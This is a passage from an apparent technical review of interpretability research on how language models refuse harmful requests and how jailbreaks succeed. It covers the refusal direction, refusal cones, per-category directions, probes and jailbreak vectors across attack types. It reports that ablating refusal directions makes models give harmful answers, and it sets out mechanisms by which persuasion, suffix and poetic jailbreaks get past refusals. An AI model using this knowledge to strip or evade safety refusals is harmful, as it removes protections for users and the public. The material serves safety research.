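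Transfer also seems to depend on the task. Sequence completion, also a copying task, was the only task in which all of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred both ways. Copying may have one robust mechanism in most models, which would make it a poor guide to tasks such as refusal.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured a circuit's success by counting correct answers, whereas Rai and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores the circuit reproduces. A circuit can lose much of that gap and still rank the right answer first, so transfer will tend to look better when researchers count correct answers.

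Wu and colleagues found that the circuits for two groups of sentence templates had almost no connections in common, which is harder to classify. Their main evidence is overlap, a poor guide to mechanism, but near-zero overlap is far below the 0.366 that proved harmless in Pythia-1.4B. In one case, they also used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. This suggests a real difference, but a transfer test between the two groups would be better evidence than one failed intervention.

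### What one-way transfer can mean

One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap, but the copying study suggests that circuit size can also explain it. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were larger and answered 92.1% of prompts with common words correctly, while circuits found on common words answered 71.7% of prompts with rarer words correctly. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger circuits containing most of the connections in the smaller ones. In the verb task, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

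Circuit size can't easily explain the one-way transfer that Rai and colleagues found, because they kept the top 5% of connections in every circuit. A weak standard of comparison might explain it. The BABA circuit in GPT-2 Small counted as transferring to ABBA prompts because the ABBA circuit's own score there was also mediocre. A mediocre score is easier to match than a good one, so transfer to a class whose own circuit scores poorly is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

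### How to tell noise from different mechanisms

To find out whether two groups of prompts use different mechanisms, researchers can work through four steps.

1. Repeat the extraction. Find circuits on several separate samples from each group. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three samples, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the connections that recur in most of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. If circuits from different groups overlap about as much as circuits from the same group, overlap gives no evidence of two mechanisms.
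2. Measure the noise floor. Test each circuit on new prompts from its own group, and record how much the score varies with both the test prompts and the prompts used to find the circuit. A shortfall on the other group has to exceed this variation before it counts as a failure.
3. Run transfer tests in both directions, with circuits of similar size. Keep only the selected connections. Many studies also keep every other outgoing connection of the selected components, which raised the accuracy of the strict core in Pythia-1.4B by 0.85 and would hide most failures. If both directions succeed and the circuits explain their own groups well, the difference in structure is probably unimportant. Large failures in both directions are good evidence of different mechanisms. If only one direction fails, check the circuits' sizes and their scores on their own groups before concluding that one mechanism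 includes the other.
4. Swap internal states between prompts from the two groups at an intermediate step, before the model has settled on its answer. If the later steps use the swapped state normally, the groups probably share those steps. A failed swap is less conclusive, because the intervention itself may have disrupted the model.

At each step it helps to include a pair of groups that should share a mechanism and a pair that shouldn't, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their two-rule task. Otherwise a negative result may only mean that the test is too weak.

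Comparing two attribution graphs requires a slightly different procedure. Tracing the same prompt again with the same transcoder and settings gives the same graph, so a repeat needs a harmless rewording of the prompt or a second transcoder. Each graph explains a single prompt, so it doesn't provide a circuit to transfer directly to the other. Researchers can instead suppress the corresponding groups of features on both prompts, compare the effects on the output, and then swap those groups between the prompts. The swap is particularly useful because it can show that two features with different labels do the same job.

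## Averages over many harmful prompts

Researchers can compare two traced prompts by swapping features between them, but they can't do that for every pair in a class as large as harmful requests. To draw conclusions about refusal in general, they usually measure one quantity on many prompts and average it. Lindsey and colleagues both traced individual refusals in Haiku and took averages of this kind.

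### The most influential features across 200 requests

Lindsey and colleagues generated an attribution graph for each of 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that tests which unsafe requests a model refuses. The benchmark contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories of harm. In an unbalanced dataset, the most common topics would dominate the average. *SORRY-Bench* examined ten older datasets and found that tests about self-harm were less than a third as common as tests about fraud. Lindsey and colleagues describe their 200 prompts as diverse but don't say how they selected them.

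The researchers ranked the features by their average influence on the output. The usual way to calculate influence is to take the absolute value of every edge in the graph, rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The influence of every node on every other is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct connections, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. If a feature has an edge of 0.5 to a second feature, which has an edge of 0.2 to the output "I", that path adds 0.1 to the first feature's influence on "I".

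Several dozen features were consistently influential on the prompts that Haiku refused. This is broader evidence than a single graph can give. It also avoids one of the biases in the published case studies, because a computer can rank features in all 200 graphs, whether or not a person could make sense of them. But the ranking leaves out whatever the transcoder failed to capture, so a refusal like the one for "B O M B", where the path led back to error nodes, would add little to it.

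An average influence doesn't show how many prompts a feature mattered for, and Lindsey and colleagues don't define "consistently" or report how often each feature was influential. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that works against refusal can rank as high as one that promotes it. The researchers also don't report suppressing these features across the 200 prompts, so the evidence that the features cause refusals comes from the graphs.

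The features clustered weakly into several groups with related meanings. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

### Global weights

The same features also had strong connections to each other in the model's global weights, which estimate how strongly one feature drives another regardless of the prompt. The raw connection $V_{s \to t}$ from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has no practical effect if the two are never active together. The version that Lindsey and colleagues used, called target-weighted expected residual attribution, corrects for this:

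$$W_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} \, V_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two features' activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the typical activation of $s$ when $t$ is active. If $s$ is inactive whenever $t$ is active, the global weight is zero, however strong the raw connection is.

The researchers started from a general feature for harmful requests and followed the global weights in both directions. They found features for particular harms upstream, such as backdoors in computer systems, and refusal features downstream, deeper in the model. The features for particular harms respond mostly to ordinary text rather than to conversations with an assistant.

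Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore hypothesise that the model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that finetuning connects them to general features for harmful requests.

The bleach graph shows one route into the harmful-request features, through the dangers of mixing chemicals. The global weights show the model's other routes, including ones from features that were inactive on that prompt. This makes it more plausible that the bleach refusal follows a general pattern. But the weights don't show which route a given prompt takes. They also leave out information that attention carries from one word to another, which is where the acronym jailbreak seems to have interfered with refusal.

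### The refusal direction

The best-known pooled result about refusal is older than attribution graphs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the average activations:

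$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|} \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|} \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the model's vector for prompt $t$ at a given layer and a given position after the user's request. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction. The researchers used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose the candidate that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

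They then removed the chosen direction from the model's activations at every layer and position:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. On 100 new harmful instructions, which the models normally refused almost without exception, removing the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction had the opposite effect on harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

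For six of the models, the researchers also reported what share of 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, produced a harmful answer. They removed the direction by editing the models' weights, which has the same effect as removing it while the models run.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
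| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, Llama-2 still gave no harmful answer to most requests with the direction removed. Even in the best case in the table, about 16% of requests did not produce a harmful answer. So the direction has a large effect, but in some settings it doesn't account for all of the model's resistance. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as closer to an existence proof that such a direction exists than to a careful study of how to extract it. They also say its meaning is unclear, since it could represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

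### What a mean can hide

Suppose that a model represents half of harmful prompts as $(1, 0)$, the other half as $(0, 1)$, and harmless prompts as $(0, 0)$. The difference in means is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its cosine similarity with each kind of harmful prompt is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.71$$

The mean direction resembles both groups fairly well but describes neither, because no prompt has activations that point that way.

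One advantage of pooled directions is that researchers test them on prompts they didn't use to find them, which they rarely do with single traces. Arditi and colleagues kept their training and test prompts separate, so the direction could have failed on the test prompts, and its success rate there gives an estimate for a class. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the 159 test requests once the researchers had removed both the direction and the system prompt. If those requests were a random sample of some class, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 86%.

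Testing on new prompts wouldn't expose the problem in the example. Removing the mean direction from $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, which halves the signal along the prompt's own direction, and the same happens to $(0, 1)$. If the model refuses whenever either signal exceeds 0.6, it no longer refuses any prompt, even though it never used the removed direction. Measuring how far each prompt points along the mean direction wouldn't help either, because both groups would score 0.71.

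The test supports the claim that the direction matters on average and that removing it is enough to prevent refusal on a known share of prompts. It doesn't show that the model refuses each of those prompts in the same way. A circuit found on a mixture of two tasks can mislead similarly, because it may work well on both even if the model handles them differently.

An uneven mixture is easier to detect. If 90% of the prompts are $(1, 0)$ and 10% are $(0, 1)$, the mean is $(0.9, 0.1)$, and removing it leaves about 99% of the minority's signal. The model would still refuse the minority, and the overall success rate would be 90%. A researcher who reported only that rate might attribute the failures to noise. Success rates by category would show that the failures were concentrated in one group, provided that the categories matched the two mechanisms.

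Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, object to explanations that cover all prompts at once. They argue that a jailbreak may work for one category of request, such as violence, and fail for another, such as cyberattacks, and that different jailbreaks may act on different internal concepts.

### Cones of refusal directions

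Later research has shown that the direction Arditi and colleagues found is one of many that control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions by optimisation instead of computing a difference in means. Each region is a cone, made up of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \cdots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

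where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to each other. The coefficients can't be negative, so that every direction in the cone strengthens refusal. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 vectors from it, removed each one from the model, and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

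In the two-direction example, the cone built on $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ contains every direction between them, including their mean. A single direction can therefore control refusal even when refusal has more than one dimension, so controlling refusal with one direction is weak evidence that the model has only one refusal direction.

However, a cone doesn't show that different prompts use different directions. The success rate for each sampled vector is itself an average over prompts, and a five-dimensional cone could arise because every harmful prompt uses all five dimensions. The right angles don't guarantee separate mechanisms either. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them, so they proposed a stricter test of independence.

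### Separate directions for separate kinds of refusal

Another approach is to compute a direction for each category and compare them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did this for eleven categories, using 32 prompts that should be refused and 32 benign ones for each. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities, or treated it as human. One contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

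In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between two of the eleven directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal. The safety directions formed one cluster, and the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests formed another. The similarities may be somewhat inflated, because ten of the directions were computed with the same pool of benign prompts.

When Joad and colleagues added each direction to the model, the effects were nearly the same: refusals rose on both harmful and benign prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. For instance, the direction from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human. But at the strength they report for Gemma, the model refused at least 93% of benign prompts whichever direction they added, which left little room for refusal rates to differ.

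Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of normally refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing after the researchers removed a direction. They computed the mixed direction using prompts from all eleven categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
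| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistaken refusals | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

In every model, the mixed direction worked better than any of the eleven individual ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a substantial common component, which is plausible given the cosines. Suppose eleven directions of equal length all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other because each combines a shared component with an unrelated part of its own. Each direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared component, while their average has a cosine of 0.96 because the unrelated parts mostly cancel. In that case the mean describes something the prompts have in common, unlike in the example with $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, where the two directions share nothing.

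The low figures for individual directions call for some caution. Arditi and colleagues removed a single safety direction from the same Qwen model and got harmful answers to 79.2% of HarmBench requests, against 12.5% here for the general safety direction. The prompts and measures differ, but such a large gap suggests that extraction details matter too. Joad and colleagues also describe a much stronger effect in their main text than in their table. They report that removing the safety direction made refusals of safety prompts collapse, while refusal rates for incomplete and unsupported requests remained at about 0.3 to 0.5.

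They next looked for the features behind these directions, using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into features in a similar way to transcoders. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

where $f_j$ is the share of prompts on which feature $j$ is active. A small core of features ranked highly across the categories, and a longer tail ranked highly in only one or a few. Unlike an average influence, $f_j$ does say how many prompts a feature was active on, although not whether it contributed to the refusal.

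Any ranking based on normal runs will also miss backup mechanisms. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. Such features would have no influence in a graph of a normal run, but they could still produce a refusal after someone removed the features that normally do.

The choice of class also matters, because models decline questions they can't answer as well as harmful requests. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise, it apologised and opened with the same "I" as in its safety refusals. In the graph, this response came from "can't answer" features. These are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names normally suppress them. When the researchers activated features for known answers, Haiku named a seemingly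 random sport. This mechanism looks quite different from the route through harmful-request features, even though the first word is the same.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two kinds of refusal on 213 matched sets of four prompts in six models. At every layer, the two kinds of refused prompt were less similar to each other than their matched controls were, so shared wording can't explain what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

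### Results by category and by prompt

Khindkar and Povarova tested two kinds of refusal separately in Gemma-2-9B-IT. One set of prompts asked for harmful help, and the other asked about the model itself, for example "What is your system prompt?" They found a direction separating each set from ordinary questions, and the two directions were about 75° apart. At one layer, they then suppressed the 250 features most closely tied to each direction.

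| Features suppressed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tied to harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Tied to questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Each intervention mostly affected its own category, which is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the angle between the directions. A single refusal rate for all the prompts would have hidden this difference between categories. But there were only 10 to 20 test prompts in each category, and the model still refused more than half of the harmful requests. It may refuse those in another way, or the researchers may have missed some of the relevant features.

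The results also depended on how refusals were counted. The table uses a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. According to a language model that judged the responses, most of the lost refusals to questions about the model under study had become polite deflections, and only 10% of responses neither refused nor deflected.

Khindkar and Povarova interpret Arditi and colleagues' single direction as a mixture of components for different categories, but their evidence for this is limited. They computed a difference-in-means direction on their own prompts and found that it had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with their direction for harmful requests. Both directions separate the same ten harmful prompts from the same ten ordinary ones. With so few prompts and 3,584 dimensions, many different directions would separate them perfectly, so the similarity may be below 1 only because the two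 methods pick different ones.

The study also gives results for individual prompts, which is rare in this literature. It added the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests to ten questions about the model and counted typical safety-refusal terms, such as "harmful" and "illegal". The average rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while the model mostly kept refusing. Before the change, five of the ten responses contained none of these terms, and one response accounted for more than half of the total. Afterwards, all ten contained them, with a median of 11.3 per 100 tokens. The increase was therefore widespread, but the average of 2.55 poorly described a typical response before the change.

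## Comparisons between kinds of jailbreak

Jailbreaks have little in common besides their success, whereas refusals of harmful requests tend to open with the same few words. Some jailbreaks give the model a persona, some argue for the request, some turn it into verse, and some append computer-optimised text. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that different jailbreaks use different mechanisms, but traced only one jailbreak.

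Researchers who have compared jailbreaks disagree about whether different types work through the same internal mechanisms. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded that different types exploit distinct features of the model. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found signs that different types work through similar mechanisms. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things.

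### Prompts that cluster by type

A simple way to compare attack types is to record the model's activations on many jailbreak prompts and see which are close together. Kirch, Field and Casper did this in an early version of the first paper, using Gemma-7B-IT and the nine attack types that worked at least 10% of the time. For each prompt, they subtracted the activation on the plain request from the activation on the same request with the attack applied. These differences clustered by attack type, as Ball and colleagues had also found. Kirch, Field and Casper took this as a sign that the types may exploit distinct mechanisms.

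The clusters show that the model represents the types of jailbreak differently, which is expected because the prompts are very different texts. They don't show whether this difference is related to why the attacks succeed, and a study of literary jailbreaks suggests that it may not be.

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 1,197 harmful prose prompts from a safety benchmark into 1,200 poems. Qwen3-14B, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems. The researchers then recorded how the model's attention was spread over each prompt while it wrote the first 50 tokens of its answer. They summarised this in 72 numbers per prompt, one for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six categories of word (such as figurative language, harmful content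 and punctuation), and trained linear probes on these numbers.

| What the probe predicted | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Poem or prose | All | 98.5% |
| Safe or unsafe answer | Prose only | 67.3% |
| Safe or unsafe answer | Poems only | 65.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the prose prompts, which the researchers balanced, and 53% on the poems. Non-linear classifiers did no better at predicting safety. In a three-dimensional projection, the poems formed a compact cluster in which safe and unsafe answers were thoroughly mixed. The model answered more than half of the poems safely, but someone who saw only that cluster might conclude that poems have their own jailbreak mechanism.

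The weak safety result doesn't show that the model processes style and safety separately. When the researchers recorded these numbers, the model was already writing either a safe or an unsafe answer, so a sensitive measure should have distinguished the two easily. The researchers kept only the strongest of 40 attention heads at each position and then averaged over many layers and words, which may have removed the signal. They also examined only attention, in one model, and suggest that safety-relevant computation probably involves other components.

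The researchers also tested whether any one poetic device was responsible, using 30 pairs of prompts for each device. Removing the rhyme scheme from successful poems moved 5 of 30 towards refusal, and adding one to prose prompts made 7 of 30 answers unsafe. The researchers attribute those seven to wording changes forced by the rhyme, not to rhyme itself. They conclude that many small irregularities add up. With 30 pairs the estimates are rough (5 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%), but they don't support treating even literary jailbreaks as one mechanism.

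### Predicting success on an unfamiliar type

In a more demanding test, Kirch and colleagues applied 35 types of attack to 300 harmful requests and used an automatic grader to decide which attempts succeeded. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. The other 300 may be the requests without any attack. LOCA, a later method for explaining one jailbreak at a time, reuses this dataset.

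They trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. If success depends on the same features in every type of jailbreak, a probe trained on some types should also work on the others.

In the early version, on Gemma, Kirch and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Probe | New attempts of familiar types | Types left out of training (average of nine) |
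|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 64% |
| Non-linear | 87% | 59% |

On some left-out types, the probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The later version covers five models: Gemma, two Llama models, a Qwen model and a Mistral model. Kirch and colleagues report accuracy above 80% on familiar types for the Llama and Mistral models, and at least 70% for the other two. Average accuracy on left-out types was typically below 70%. The probes carried over consistently better only for the Mistral model, which Kirch and colleagues describe as not safety-finetuned.

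The drop is real, but it overstates how different the types are. Attack types varied enormously in how often they worked on Gemma, from a median of 4% up to 83%, so a probe could do well on familiar types just by recognising which type it was looking at. The early version contains enough information to estimate how well. The test set had 440 attempts, a fifth of a balanced dataset, which implies about 2,200 attempts in all, half of them successful. Eight types had success rates of 16% or more and supplied about 801 of the 1,100 successes. Suppose that a probe predicts success for those eight types and failure for all the others. If the researchers balanced the data by discarding failures at random, the probe would also be right about some 919 failures, and its accuracy would be

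$$\frac{801 + 919}{2200} \approx 78\%$$

A probe that recognises only the type of attack would fall from 78% accuracy to 50% on a single left-out type with equal numbers of successes and failures. The linear probe's 93% on familiar types is well above 78%, so it had learned something more, but part of its drop to 64% on left-out types probably reflects the loss of this shortcut. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have overfitted to attack types. It would be better to compare the 64% with the probe's accuracy within each familiar type, where recognising the type doesn't help.

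A probe can also rank attempts correctly and still have low accuracy. An unfamiliar type of jailbreak may shift all the activations so far that the probe predicts success every time, even though successful attempts still score higher than failed ones. The test sets were small too. On the smallest, which had 62 attempts, a probe guessing at random could easily score anywhere from 38% to 62%.

The Mistral exception has two possible explanations. Mistral had no safety finetuning to get around, so the attacks may all succeed for much the same reason. The median attack also worked 26% of the time on Mistral, compared with 2% to 10% on the other four models, so the probes had many more successful examples to learn from.

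### A vector that counters other types

Ball and colleagues tested whether attack types share a mechanism by intervening. They used 352 harmful requests, 25 types of jailbreak and four open models, including Vicuna 13B. For each type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the activations on a request with the jailbreak and on the same request without it:

$$v_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^{\text{with } A} - x_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

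Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak while the model responded to jailbreaks of another type, which made the other jailbreaks less effective. They included a random vector as a control, since a strong enough push in any direction might disrupt a jailbreak. The version published two years later, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), stresses that the vector worked on types with dissimilar meanings and concludes that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism". Panickssery is Rimsky's later name.

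This is better evidence of something shared than clusters or probes could give, because the intervention changed what the model did. It's less clear what is shared. A successful jailbreak gets the model to answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse, so part of its vector probably just represents the change from refusing to complying. Subtracting that part would push the model back towards refusal, whatever had caused it to comply. Similarly, Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse even harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, but this doesn't show that the harmless requests had a mechanism in common.

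Ball and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that jailbreaks make the model represent the request as less harmful. They found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced a measure of harmfulness in the activations, but the types that reduced it most weren't clearly the ones that succeeded most often. If jailbreaks worked mainly by stopping the model from recognising harm, one would expect larger reductions to go with higher success rates. A threshold could hide this relationship, because once the harmfulness signal is low enough for the model to comply, lowering it further would make no difference.

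### Recognising harm and complying anyway

Finding out whether a jailbreak hides the harm or only prevents the refusal requires telling the model's harmfulness signal apart from its refusal signal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that they could do this by measuring at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the fixed markers that the chat format adds to the end of every message. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

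One study compared requests on which models made mistakes, either answering harmful ones or refusing harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the models' internal representations of harmful requests they had answered mostly resembled those of other harmful requests. At the end of the whole input, they resembled those of harmless requests the models had answered. The refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. So the earlier position mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse it.

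To test for causal effects, Zhao and colleagues took the difference in means at each position as a direction and added it to the model's activations. They also added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The question distinguishes a judgement that the request is harmful, which leads to "Certainly", from a general tendency to refuse, which leads to "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

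The researchers then applied the harmfulness measure to jailbreaks that had succeeded. They scored each prompt by whether its activation at the end of the instruction was closer to typical harmful requests or to typical harmless ones, averaged over the layers. Since every one of these prompts was harmful, the accuracy of this score as a detector is also the share of successful jailbreaks that the model still represented as harmful:

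| Type of jailbreak | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

These figures are the closest this literature comes to measuring prevalence. In Llama-2, the successful suffixes and templates all left the harmfulness signal in place, so those jailbreaks must have worked at a later stage, by weakening the refusal. More than half of the persuasion prompts instead moved the request to the harmless side. But the type of attack doesn't reliably predict how it works. Persuasion prompts split into two substantial groups in every model, and templates moved the request to the harmless side about half the time in Qwen2 but never in either Llama model.

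The percentages depend on where Zhao and colleagues drew the line between harmful and harmless. They set it at zero but say the right value may be different, so comparisons between jailbreak types within one model are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. The scores are also only measurements of the activations. The researchers tested their directions causally on ordinary requests but didn't show that restoring the harmfulness signal would stop a persuasion jailbreak.

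The traced jailbreak in Haiku involved both kinds of failure in turn. The harm signal was weak at first, and later it was active but usually not strong enough to stop Haiku mid-sentence.

Zhao and colleagues' results also raise doubt about the reduced perception of harm that Ball and colleagues report. They list Ball and colleagues' 2024 paper among studies that measure at the end of the whole input. They argue that jailbreaks may resemble harmless requests at that position simply because the model accepts both. If so, Ball and colleagues may have mistaken a weaker refusal signal for a weaker harmfulness signal. The criticism may not fully apply, however, because Kirch, Field and Casper, who borrowed Ball and colleagues' activation differences for their clusters, took them at the last token of the instruction, the position that Zhao and colleagues associate with harm.

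### How the same jailbreaks can look both alike and different

A jailbreak vector captures what a type of attack adds to a request on average, while a probe for success captures what separates successful attempts from failed ones. Both groups' results could therefore come from the same model.

Suppose that activations have three components. Both attack types raise the first, which makes the model more willing to comply. Only type A uses the second, and only type B uses the third. On average, type A adds $(1, 1, 0)$ and type B adds $(1, 0, 1)$. The model complies only if the first component is above 0.5 and the attack's own component is above 1, which happens for about half of the requests. Subtracting A's vector from a type B attempt gives

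$$(1, 0, b) - (1, 1, 0) = (0, -1, b)$$

The first component is now zero, so the model refuses, and A's vector has countered a type B jailbreak. But a probe trained on type A learns to use the second component, which determines whether a type A attempt succeeds. That component is zero in every type B attempt, so the probe makes the same prediction for all of them and scores 50% on a balanced test.

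In a real model, different attacks would probably share a late step, close to the decision to refuse or comply, and reach it through separate earlier steps. The traced refusals in Haiku followed this pattern, with separate routes for chemicals and weapons leading to the same refusal features. Zhao and colleagues found something similar across categories of harm, where the refusal directions were more alike than the harmfulness directions.

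Kirch and colleagues favour another explanation, that the important features are non-linear and that linear methods such as Ball and colleagues' vectors miss them. Their evidence comes from steering the model with the probes. In the early version, Gemma gave harmful answers to 17% of harmful requests without steering, 26% with the linear probe and 74% with the non-linear one. But the non-linear method adjusts each activation repeatedly, while the linear one adds the same vector everywhere, so the non-linear method may simply be the more powerful intervention. In the later version, they also evaluated the steering on 100 plain requests with no jailbreak, a test that can't show whether features learned from one attack type matter for another.

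Non-linearity doesn't explain the poor transfer either. On Gemma, the non-linear probe did slightly worse than the linear one on jailbreak types left out of training. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features neither kind of probe detects, and say that by "universal" they mean features simple enough for current probes to find. The idea that jailbreaks have different early causes but share a late step fits the results better, but nobody has tested this directly.

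### Observations that would settle it

Researchers could first remove from each jailbreak vector the part that lies along the refusal direction, then repeat the subtraction across types. If the vectors no longer counter other types, the types have been shown to share only the model's eventual compliance. If the vectors still work, the types share something earlier. Repeating the experiment layer by layer would help to locate what they share, since types that converge late should counter each other only in the later layers.

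Another test is to restore the harmfulness signal in successful jailbreaks of every type. If all jailbreaks work by hiding the harm from the model, it should start refusing each type again. If Zhao and colleagues are right, it should refuse the persuasion prompts that had scored as harmless but still answer most of the suffix prompts, which already scored as harmful. Researchers would first have to check that the harmfulness direction can produce refusals in the model they are using. It did so for up to 94% of harmless requests in Llama-3 but for far fewer in the other two models.

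The most useful change would be to score the probes by how well they rank attempts within each type of jailbreak, and to compare their scores on types they were trained on with their scores on other types. A large gap would mean that success depends on different features in different types. If non-linear probes closed the gap and linear ones didn't, the types would share features that can be detected only with a non-linear measure.

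## Explanations computed for each jailbreak separately

Jailbreaks of the same type can succeed in different ways, as Zhao and colleagues' persuasion prompts did. Researchers can find such differences by explaining each successful jailbreak separately, with a method that needs little enough compute to run on hundreds of them. Kumar and Ahuja built one such method, LOCA (local, causal explanations).

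### How LOCA explains one jailbreak

LOCA starts from a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version of the same request that it answers. The aim is to find a small set of changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that makes the model refuse again, and those changes are the explanation. The researcher picks one layer of the model and follows five steps.

1. Match the tokens. The jailbreak is usually much longer than the plain request, so LOCA repeats tokens of the plain request until the lengths agree, then pairs the tokens in order. (If the jailbreak is shorter, it skips tokens instead.) The chat format's markers after the user's message are the same in both prompts and pair up exactly.
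2. Rank the possible changes. Each possible change combines one token of the jailbreak with one concept, meaning a direction from a sparse autoencoder. The change gives the token the value that its partner in the refused prompt has along that direction.
3. Make the change with the best score, and leave everything else about the token as it was.
4. Run the model on the changed activations, recompute all the scores and choose the next change.
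5. Stop when the refusal returns.

The score estimates how far a change would move the model's output towards the refusal:

$$d(i, v) = \left(\nabla_{h_i} \mathrm{KL} \cdot v\right)\left((h'_i - h_i) \cdot v\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, $h'_i$ is its partner's activation, and $v$ is the concept's direction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the probabilities for the first output token differ between the refused prompt and the jailbreak. The first factor is how fast this divergence changes as the activation moves along $v$, and the second is how far the activation would move. If the divergence falls by 0.5 per unit and the activation would move 2 units, the predicted fall is 1. LOCA picks the change with the largest predicted fall.

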